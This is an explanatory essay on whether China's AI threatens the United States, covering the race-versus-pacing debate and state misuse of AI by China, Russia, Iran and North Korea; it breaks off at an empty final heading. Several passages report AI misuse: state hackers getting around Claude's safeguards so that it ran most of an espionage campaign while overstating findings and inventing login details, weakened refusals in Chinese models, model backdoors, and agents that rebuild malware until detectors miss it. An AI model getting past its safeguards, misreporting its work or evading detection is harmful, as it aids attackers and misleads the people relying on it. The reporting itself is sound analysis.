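# China's AI as a security concern for the United States, and the case for restraint

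## What is the dispute about?

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence, and since about 2017 many American officials, analysts and technology companies have described the two countries as being in a race. They fear that the Chinese government would use advanced AI against the United States through cyberattacks, weapons or economic power, and they usually conclude that America must stay ahead. Others, including some who share this fear, think that racing is itself dangerous and that a slower pace would leave Americans safer.

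On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, two of his biggest rivals, backed him, but President Trump did not. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and he called the companies' fears a hoax. He accepted that AI needs some regulation, but AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he worried about ceding America's edge over China and thought that winning would help with the risks.

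Most of the loudest voices in this dispute have a stake in the outcome. The media scholar Dave Karpf noted that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down, the company was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, though Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that protect the leading firms. The New York Times found that Sacks himself held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped AI policy, a finding repeated in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Sacks says that ethics officials signed off. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they are a good reason to check each one.

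### The technology at issue

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models improve quickly enough that a frontier model from last year is now ordinary. In late 2026 the American examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Developers train such a model by feeding huge amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, while a program gradually changes the numbers to improve the outputs.

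All that adjusting takes *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI. Engineers count the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and specialised chips do nearly all of it. A company with more chips can train a larger model, run more experiments and serve more customers. Governments can withhold compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI, because the best chips depend on very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and China cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that is very concerned about AI, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. It has only roughly 16 times as much to use, because Chinese companies buy, rent and sometimes smuggle American chips. *Export controls* are legal limits on selling named countries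 or companies chips, chipmaking equipment or access to either.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. Its developer can keep the file on its own servers and charge for access, as the leading American companies mostly do. If the developer publishes the file instead, the model has *open weights*, which means anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. Most of the big Chinese companies publish their best models, which has made the models popular everywhere, including in the United States, but has not made the companies rich. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

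*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers (and the reasoning, where it can get it), and trains its own model to imitate them. This can transfer part of the stronger model's ability at a much lower cost. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but if the figure is even roughly right, some of China's speed comes from America's, which complicates the idea of a race. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls the wider effect "drafting", a cycling term for riding in the leader's slipstream. Distillation is only one of the ways Chinese companies do this.

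In this dispute, *the lead* means the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lead averages about seven months. Sacks has said it is six to nine months, and concluded that "every month counts".

Whether a few months matter depends largely on two ideas about where AI is going. One is *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, which nobody has built. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI in general, so an American official who talks about limits on SI may well mean systems that already exist. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement from September 2026 that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the term.

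*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating loop. A limited version already exists. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). In the full version, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks today's AI cannot do this but AI of the near future might.

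People who agree on every fact about China can still disagree about how alarming a seven-month American lead in AI would be, because they expect AI to improve in different ways. If it improves at a steady rate, China would get each new ability seven months after America does, and the lead would be modest. If each generation of AI builds the next one faster than the last, seven months could come to separate the two countries by several generations, and the leading country might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority to dominate all its rivals. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) doubt that this would happen. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual bottlenecks, so that a rival would catch up soon after its own systems began helping to build their successors. No experiment has settled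 this question yet.

### Capability, intent and response

The *race framing* describes AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. It combines the claims that China is capable at AI, that its government would use AI to harm the United States, and that racing is the right response. People who accept one of these claims tend to accept the others too, but they shouldn't, because each needs its own evidence.

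The claim that China is capable in AI is the easiest to support. In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, identified China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Hardly anyone disputes that, although "capable" can mean different things. The education writer Stefan Bauschard points out that America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he argues that a lead matters where it changes what one side can do to the other, which a leaderboard ranking does not show.

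Showing intent takes different evidence from showing capability: what the Chinese government has done with the technology it already has, what its officials and officers write, and what it would stand to gain. American arguments often omit this evidence. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". That describes a capability and leaves the reader to assume the intent, though the reader may be right to assume it. Bauschard himself wants America to keep up in drones and cyber defence, but he objects to people invoking "China" in place of an argument.

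People have invoked competition with China in Washington policy debates for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives several examples. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America (a different Sacks) told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article's writer also sees evidence that the race story misrepresents what China wants from AI.

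Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued bluntly that the United States should respond by racing. He said that "speed wins" in military AI, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. China's companies could match America's without its government planning to use the results against anyone. A hostile government doesn't need a frontier model, since a year-old one that it can download for free will still help its hackers, and an American lead of any length would not remove that threat. Going as fast as possible could be right even if China were harmless. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and someone who cared only about that might want to hurry. China could also be both capable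 and hostile, and racing could still be a mistake. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but they argue that knowledge in this field leaks so quickly that American acceleration speeds up China too, while the hurry reduces safety on both sides. They also warn of a *security dilemma*, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which then arms itself.

Amodei accepts the capability and the danger, and still wants to slow down. His disagreement with Trump is about the response.

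### Four responses

*Unilateral acceleration* means developing AI as fast as possible without seeking or waiting for limits on others. Trump is its most prominent advocate, and his administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", makes dominance its primary goal.

Another course is to deny China the means to develop AI by restricting its access to chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping it from renting American chips abroad, guarding model weights against theft and blocking distillation. Bessent can represent this approach. His department helped draft the chip restrictions Washington issued in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

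The remaining two are forms of *restraint*, which means deliberately limiting the speed, scale or use of one's own AI. A country can do this alone. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that the United States could slow down without a deal and probably keep its lead, since Chinese companies would have less American progress to build on. A single company can also try it, as Anthropic has by delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this kind of restraint *pacing*, which means running frontier AI development below its maximum speed so that safety work can keep up. He says it does not mean a halt.

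Or the two governments can agree on limits. The legal scholar Peter Salib favours this. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that Beijing will never sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual one. Any such deal also needs *verification*, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping it.

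Most of these are compatible, but a country cannot both accelerate and slow down AI development. An agreement that capped the speed of development would also rule out acceleration, while a narrower one would still allow it. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said after the leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026 that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. A country can make that promise and still build models as fast as it likes.

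Denial combines most easily with the other three. Trump's administration pairs it with acceleration, Salib would use the threat of it as leverage for a deal, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow down at home and seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". But acceleration does not require denial. Sacks, who thought every month counted, pushed to loosen the limits on Nvidia's foreign sales. So did Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which stood to sell more chips. He argued that selling more of them to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

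The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points to a tension in Amodei's package, under which America would slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. This is mathematically possible, since the lead can grow while both countries slow down, but it is harder to achieve diplomatically. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Three days later Xi asked Trump for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Global Times is Chinese state media and has every reason to present the two events together, but the order of events is correct, and anyone who wants both chip controls and a treaty has to account for that sequence.

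### Chronology

- 2017: China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.
- 2019: The American and Dutch governments begin to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few people had heard of, releases a model that rivals the best American ones. Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in market value in a day.
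- July 2025: The White House publishes "Winning the Race".
- January 2026: Washington approves sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing tells its AI companies to hold off.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing, and Trump rejects the idea the next day.
- Late September 2026: Trump and Xi, meeting in Washington, agree to set up a channel for AI safety. They had already met in Beijing in May, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
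- 19 November 2026: The two leaders meet for the third time that year, in Shenzhen, and promise more cooperation on AI without announcing a major breakthrough.

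## What could the Chinese government do with advanced AI to harm the United States?

The feared uses of Chinese AI range from picking targets in a war over Taiwan to putting Communist Party doctrine into software that Americans download. Chinese state bodies already do some of these things. For others, the only evidence is contracts and patents, and a few are possible but nobody has caught China doing them.

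The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gives AI about a page in its *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026. The agencies write that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, and that it is using a big talent pool, large datasets, government money and foreign partnerships to spread AI at home and abroad. They also list what AI can do for any military, such as influencing targeting, helping to design weapons and making drones more autonomous, but they don't describe China doing these things. In a separate passage, they call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, without mentioning AI. An unclassified document may leave out a lot, and The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that this one understates cyber risks and China's strategy on Taiwan.

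*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) goes into far more detail. Daniel Remler worked on AI policy at the State Department and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assessed models from seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. (His summary lists Baidu instead of ByteDance.) He relied on public benchmarks, the developers' documentation, threat reports and accounts of how people use the models, and ran no tests of his own. He sorted the risks into three groups: physical force (including cyberattacks and biological weapons), belief and perception (including surveillance and propaganda), and economic power. Within each group, he separated the Chinese state's use of AI from the effects of Chinese models spreading around the world.

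He gave his verdicts in words, without scores. He also argued for judging Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones, since a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if a better American one exists. That seems right, but it makes the age of the evidence important. Many of the tests he relies on concern DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, and he warned in June 2026 that his findings would soon be out of date. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the study.

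### Military targeting, drones and command

A modern military collects more images, intercepts and reports than its analysts can review. AI models can sort this material, propose and rank targets, track supplies and assess the damage after a strike, so that commanders can act sooner. Strategists in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call their version of this "intelligentized warfare". American planners worry that it could give China the advantage in a fight over Taiwan.

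The best example of AI doing this in a real war comes from the US military. Remler cites reports that Anthropic's Claude models assisted with targeting in Iran in 2026, when the US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The public evidence on China's military use of AI consists mostly of procurement records and patents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, analysed PLA procurement data. According to Remler, it found that the PLA is adopting more advanced Chinese AI, particularly from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that at least some units are beginning to apply it to intelligence work. Beihang University, an important research partner of the PLA, has filed patents for using DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decisions about how to respond to small, slow, low-flying threats. Patents are weaker evidence than contracts,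 which show only that someone in the military wants a tool and has the money for it.

Remler considers Chinese models good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning, but immature for most other military purposes. Large models need too much power to run aboard a weapon, and a model on a distant server answers too slowly. Current systems also perform poorly when signals are jammed or sensors are damaged. Officers would have to connect the models to old software and learn when to trust them, which is slow in any army. He thinks the PLA can overcome all of these problems, partly by using smaller, compressed models, but he admits that unclassified sources alone can't establish how ready it is. Those sources show preparation and some early use away from the front. He reports no case of the PLA using a language model to choose a target in combat.

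Remler's evidence on biological weapons is more about carelessness than plans. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions of a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%, and no Chinese developer's technical paper mentions testing for biological risks. Some safeguards weakened sharply when the developers moved to reasoning models. On one benchmark of harmful biology questions, ByteDance's models went from refusing 96% to refusing 7%, and the refusals returned only after public results revealed the drop. Remler calls the risk concerning but uncertain. He also grants that the Chinese government may gain little from such a model because it already has plenty of scientists, so the more immediate danger is that someone else will download one.

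### Cyber espionage and sabotage

AI helps hackers mainly by doing work that used to take a large skilled team. With it, a few operators can examine many targets at once and sort through whatever they steal. Hackers who get into a network to spy can also use that access to break it. The U.S. Intelligence Community says that China is positioning itself inside American systems in advance, and that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. This threat is older than today's AI models, and the agencies don't say how much AI adds to it.

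Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best documented use of AI by Chinese state hackers. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It attributed the activity "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and got around Claude's safeguards. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

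Most of the attempts seem to have failed. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, though the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, such as login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations.

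Outsiders doubted two parts of this story. One was the link to Beijing. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence he couldn't share. This evidence points to China, but readers have to take much of it on trust. The published report contains no technical details, such as the attackers' server addresses, that would let other security teams look for the same group.

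The other doubt was about how much the AI did on its own. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* described equal parts alarm and scepticism, and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers were much more measured than Anthropic. Some said that AI agents still couldn't complete long tasks without human help, and that they automated attacks little better than tools hackers have had for decades. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. The 80 to 90% figure also measures only the share of the work the AI did, and a person who picks the targets and approves each escalation can do a tenth of the work and still make every important decision. Anthropic also had a commercial reason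 to rate the AI's abilities highly, since it used the report to recommend AI for cyber defence.

The doubts about autonomy now look less justified. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly. These claims again come from Anthropic, but they now rest on a series of cases.

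But GTG-1002 used an American model, so it is weak evidence about Chinese ones. On a standard set of hacking exercises, leading Chinese models of late 2025 could handle straightforward tasks but needed human guidance for complex ones. Remler thought they might become a serious help to attackers sometime in 2026. Yet he also wrote, in the present tense, that Chinese AI systems "are powering cyber campaigns against U.S. infrastructure". For that sentence, CNAS cites a laboratory evaluation of DeepSeek's models and a press release in which two senators warned about Chinese hackers using AI. The evaluation supports other claims in the sentence, but it isn't evidence of a campaign. The press release came out three weeks after Anthropic's report on GTG-1002's campaign, which ran on Claude.

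The missing evidence isn't reassuring either. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the hackers were using Anthropic's servers. A group that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines leaves no such trail, and no company can cut off its access.

### Surveillance and repression

A population generates more posts, calls and camera footage than any police force can review, but AI can do much of that work. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic examined its own users and found that a single religious affairs intelligence office in China had replaced "many teams of analysts" and was using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Chinese officials also had Claude judge how politically sensitive people's social media posts were, then picked possible targets for what they called "control", which could mean coercive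 questioning or closer monitoring. One state security bureau wrote its own manual for using AI in surveillance.

Chinese models are also used for this work. Remler cites a leaked dataset from a server linked to Baidu. It contains prompts instructing a model to sort content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring services" and to give military, social and political material the highest priority. SenseTime and iFlytek, which make face and voice recognition software, have used DeepSeek-R1 and other models to improve their products.

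Most of the victims are Chinese citizens, so this is a human rights problem before it is an American security problem. But it also directly threatens Chinese dissidents living in America. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a group linked to China had used AI models to build software that monitored social media posts by people in the West and alerted China's security services in real time, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

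Staying ahead of China in AI would do little to stop any of this. Klein told Axios that AI makes surveillance cheaper but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target, and none of the cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it has seen such users switch to open models when its safeguards became too much trouble.

### Influence operations

Language models can write fluent posts in any major language, invent personas to post them, and run thousands of fake accounts at very low cost. China-linked operators were early to try this. According to Microsoft, one group spread AI-generated images in August 2023 alongside claims that the US government was behind the wildfires in Hawaii.

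Later operations were more organised. Remler describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that used a DeepSeek-powered system to build psychological profiles and generate fake personalities for campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Its clients included the PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user had tried to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The user appeared to be part of a standing programme with thousands of coordinated accounts. The operation aimed most directly at Americans is Green Cicada, a network of thousands of social media accounts that the Australian security firm CyberCX traced to a researcher at Zhipu. Zhipu has close government ties, but the link to its researcher doesn't establish that the Chinese state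 ran the network.

There is good evidence that Chinese state bodies use AI for propaganda, but very little evidence that this propaganda works. Remler doesn't show that any of these campaigns changed many minds.

American intelligence agencies used to pay more attention to AI disinformation from China. Dawn reported that in 2025 they wrote that the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate personas and enable attack networks. Defense One pointed out that the 2026 assessment does not mention disinformation. The omission can't mean that the operations had ended, because OpenAI had published the Takaichi case only the month before.

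### Chinese models in American hands

Americans also worry about Chinese AI that they choose to use themselves. If they use a model through the developer's own service, their questions and documents pass through Chinese infrastructure. If they download the weights and run the model on their own computers, their data stays there, but any flaws in the model remain.

Chinese models come with censorship. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, asked several models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, and measured how far the answers repeated Communist Party talking points. It ran the models locally, so the results reflect the weights, not a filter in an app. American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3% in Chinese, and an update released four months later scored 25.7%. Moonshot's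 Kimi K2 Thinking scored around 25% and an Alibaba model about 14%. The bias is well established, but Remler's conclusion that it deepens with every new model rests on only two versions of DeepSeek and one model each from two other companies.

Weak security is a more practical problem for most users. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. In tests, they sent phishing emails and handed over passwords as a result. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request touched on topics that are politically sensitive in China. The flawed code could be sabotage, but it could also come from the training data without anyone engineering it, as Remler himself suggests of some of the political bias in these models.

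A deliberately hidden flaw, or backdoor, would be much worse. Researchers have shown that it is possible to make a model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger, and Remler points to the backdoors that American regulators found in equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. He reports no case of anyone finding one in a Chinese AI model.

Remler also fears that Beijing could gain economic leverage. Saudi Aramco has integrated DeepSeek into its operations, and a large company or ministry that builds its workflows around one model can't easily swap it for another. But that difficulty doesn't by itself give Beijing a threat to make, because the developer of a downloaded model can only stop supplying updates, not switch the model off. Beijing would have more leverage over customers who rely on a Chinese company's servers, engineers and support.

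### What the state can demand of companies

Many of these risks come from products made by private companies, so the danger from the Chinese government depends partly on what it can make those companies do. Its formal legal powers are broad. Under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, every organisation and citizen must "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". The 2023 rules on generative AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. A company that discovers a security flaw in its product must report it to the government before telling the public, so the intelligence services can learn of the flaw while foreign users are still exposed. Developers say they will comply only with "lawful" requests for data, but Remler notes that in China they can't appeal to an independent court.

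*Military-civil fusion* is the policy of removing barriers between civilian technology and the armed forces, so that the PLA can use what companies and universities invent. China's leaders made it a national priority in 2017, and that year's national AI plan called for technology transfers in both directions. In CSET's data, 70% of the organisations that won AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024 were non-traditional suppliers that reported no state ownership. This shows how far fusion has reached beyond the old state arms makers, and suggests that the PLA gets much of its AI through ordinary purchases.

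Remler concedes that "practical friction slows adoption" of civilian AI by the military, but argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party. Even if so, the party can only make a company hand over what it already has. An order can't produce scarce chips, make a model work with an old command system, or teach officers when to distrust the model. The Chinese offices that used Claude for surveillance evidently found an American product more convenient than what they could have demanded from Chinese companies.

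The PLA doesn't need the National Intelligence Law to get Alibaba's open-weight models, because anyone can download them. The government's power to compel companies matters more for things they keep private, such as user data, unreleased models, undisclosed flaws and their engineers' time.

### Capability and intent

Beijing denies the accusations. According to the Washington Examiner, China's Foreign Ministry responded to the GTG-1002 report by accusing Anthropic of making claims without evidence, and said the Chinese government opposes hacking. The complaint about evidence has some merit, since Anthropic withheld a lot of information. The denial is hard to believe because American agencies blame China for more persistent hacking than any other country.

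A better objection is that American analysts read hostile intent into capabilities and planning documents. This objection could be made against Remler, who attributes the risks to the nature of the Communist Party. His evidence that Chinese models are already useful to the PLA includes two benchmarks of ordinary software engineering. He also cites China's latest five-year plan, which puts AI first among "frontier" technologies. A Chinese analyst using the same method could conclude that the United States was preparing to attack, because its AI plan is called "Winning the Race" and its defense secretary says that "speed wins". According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, Chinese leaders already believe that Washington wants to contain China and undermine party rule.

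The agencies assess China's capability and intent separately when they write about Taiwan. They judge that the PLA is making steady but uneven progress on the forces it would need to seize the island, and that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification.

The Chinese state engaged in espionage, repression and propaganda before language models existed, so there is no need to infer its intent from AI benchmarks. AI has made all three cheaper. The case for concern about battlefield AI, planted backdoors and economic coercion rests on inference. American planners can still reasonably prepare for these, because a government can change its intentions faster than its rival can build defences.

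## Do Russia, Iran and North Korea pose the same kind of threat?

China builds models that come close to the best American ones. Russia, Iran and North Korea also use AI against the United States or its allies, but nobody has shown that any of them builds frontier models. They depend on AI that other countries make.

The difference is one of degree, because China also uses American models. Its state hackers used Claude in their best-documented campaign, and its companies train their models on the outputs of American ones. But if every American company managed to cut China off tomorrow, China would still have developers who could train the next model, while Russia, Iran and North Korea would have to wait for someone else to publish, sell or lose control of one.

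The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. The Russian, Iranian and North Korean operators described in American companies' threat reports use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The company running the model might catch them, so they presumably think the model is worth that risk. This suggests that American models are better than those they could get at home, though they may have had some there.

### Ways to borrow a model

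The simplest way is to open an account. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian operators who got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Other groups automate the process. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes scripts that register premium accounts, get past phone checks and cancel immediately, as well as relay services that pool many accounts. The groups Google links to these methods are Chinese, but the tools are on public websites.

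People can run open-weight models without an account, so a provider can't cut them off by banning one. Microsoft puts open-weight models seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Anthropic believes that a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Banning the account did not affect the finished system because it ran on local models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

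A government could also steal a frontier model. Security Affairs' *Google*, an article on that company's findings, reported that state hacking groups had not breached any frontier models. In May 2026 Google still considered the models themselves hard to compromise, although hackers were increasingly attacking the software around them. A government could instead get a model from a friendly state, but there is very little evidence of this so far.

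### Russia

The most impressive case is an espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting linking the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, along with people connected to American foreign policy.

Normally, once defenders learn to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker has to write a new one, which takes time. This operator had AI agents check whether security products were detecting his malware. If they were, the agents rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it, then prepared the new version for use. In theory, this could let an attacker work faster than the people writing the detections. He also took mail records from at least eight organisations and stole the complete development kit for a drone's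 vision system. He then spent several days working out the system's design, parts and suppliers.

That theft connects the espionage to the battlefield, where Russia's use of AI worried American intelligence agencies more than its deepfakes did. In their 2025 assessment, the agencies described Moscow as a pioneer in using AI on the battlefield, particularly to counter drones, according to Defense One. Anthropic also caught Russian freelancers using Claude to develop an autonomous swarm of kamikaze drones. The freelancers' work doesn't show that the Russian army uses such software, and neither finding measures how much Russian forces rely on AI at the front.

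Russian influence operations are easier to measure, and most have done badly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers, so audience size probably mattered much more than the AI. The same user drafted plans for covert interference in Africa, with an annual budget of up to $600,000 for the most ambitious project. OpenAI found no activity on the ground matching these plans.

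Another Russian operator had more success with newspapers, using ChatGPT to write commentary that appeared on African news sites, often under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who doesn't seem to exist. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline. One piece argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The operator hoped this argument would antagonise Donald Trump's team.

The campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. ChatGPT wrote the social media posts, but much of the institute's scholarship was plagiarized. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The posts typically got few views. Google likewise found that AI had not given a breakthrough capability to any of the influence operations it tracks, Russian or otherwise.

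### Iran

Iran's cyber activity grew around its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, but Microsoft's figures don't show what effect AI had. *רק ארה"ב לפנינו* (2026), a report by the Israeli news site Ynet on Microsoft's data for the year to June 2026, says 39% of Iranian cyberattacks targeted Israel, 23% the United States and 9% the United Arab Emirates. Groups linked to Iran expanded their activity against American interests and coordinated it more closely with military action and online influence campaigns. They wiped data and tried to disrupt industrial systems.

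Their methods were mostly old. They exploited known flaws and weak passwords and sent phishing messages, which trick people into handing over login details or running malware. In more than 99% of the initial attempts on cloud systems, attackers tried common passwords on many accounts, which hackers could do long before language models existed. The best-documented use of AI in that war is still the American military's use of Claude.

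The confirmed Iranian uses of AI are more modest. APT42, a government-backed group, used AI to find official email addresses and research potential business partners so that it could approach people with a credible story, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Anthropic reported that Iranian actors had deployed a malicious Firefox extension that harvested people's identities from social networks. In June 2026, Anthropic also banned an account that was building a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Gulf, Axios reported. The platform was not yet in use, and the case doesn't establish that the Iranian government was the customer.

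### North Korea

North Korea uses AI largely to make money. For several years, its agents have taken remote IT jobs under false names and sent their salaries home. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) says that thousands of them have applied for jobs around the world, and that some turned to extortion when their employers discovered them. Professional Security quotes Microsoft's report from the same year as saying that North Korea had embedded "tens of thousands" of workers. The first figure counts applicants and the second counts people already in jobs, and the gap between them is a good reason not to rely on either.

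AI helps at every stage of this fraud. Impostors used to risk exposure through badly forged IDs, clumsy English, accents in interviews or thin online histories, and Microsoft says AI fixes all four. Once hired, the workers keep the job by using AI to translate messages, reply to colleagues and write code they don't understand, according to SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon*. Real employees use AI in much the same way, which makes the impostors hard to spot. In 2025 Anthropic found operatives using Claude in schemes against Fortune 500 companies, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

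According to New Kerala's *US Intel Warns*, American intelligence agencies think North Korea also "probably stole $2 billion" in cryptocurrency in 2025. That estimate doesn't measure AI's contribution. Google saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google thinks this gave the group more exploits than it could practically have built by hand.

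### What the companies can see

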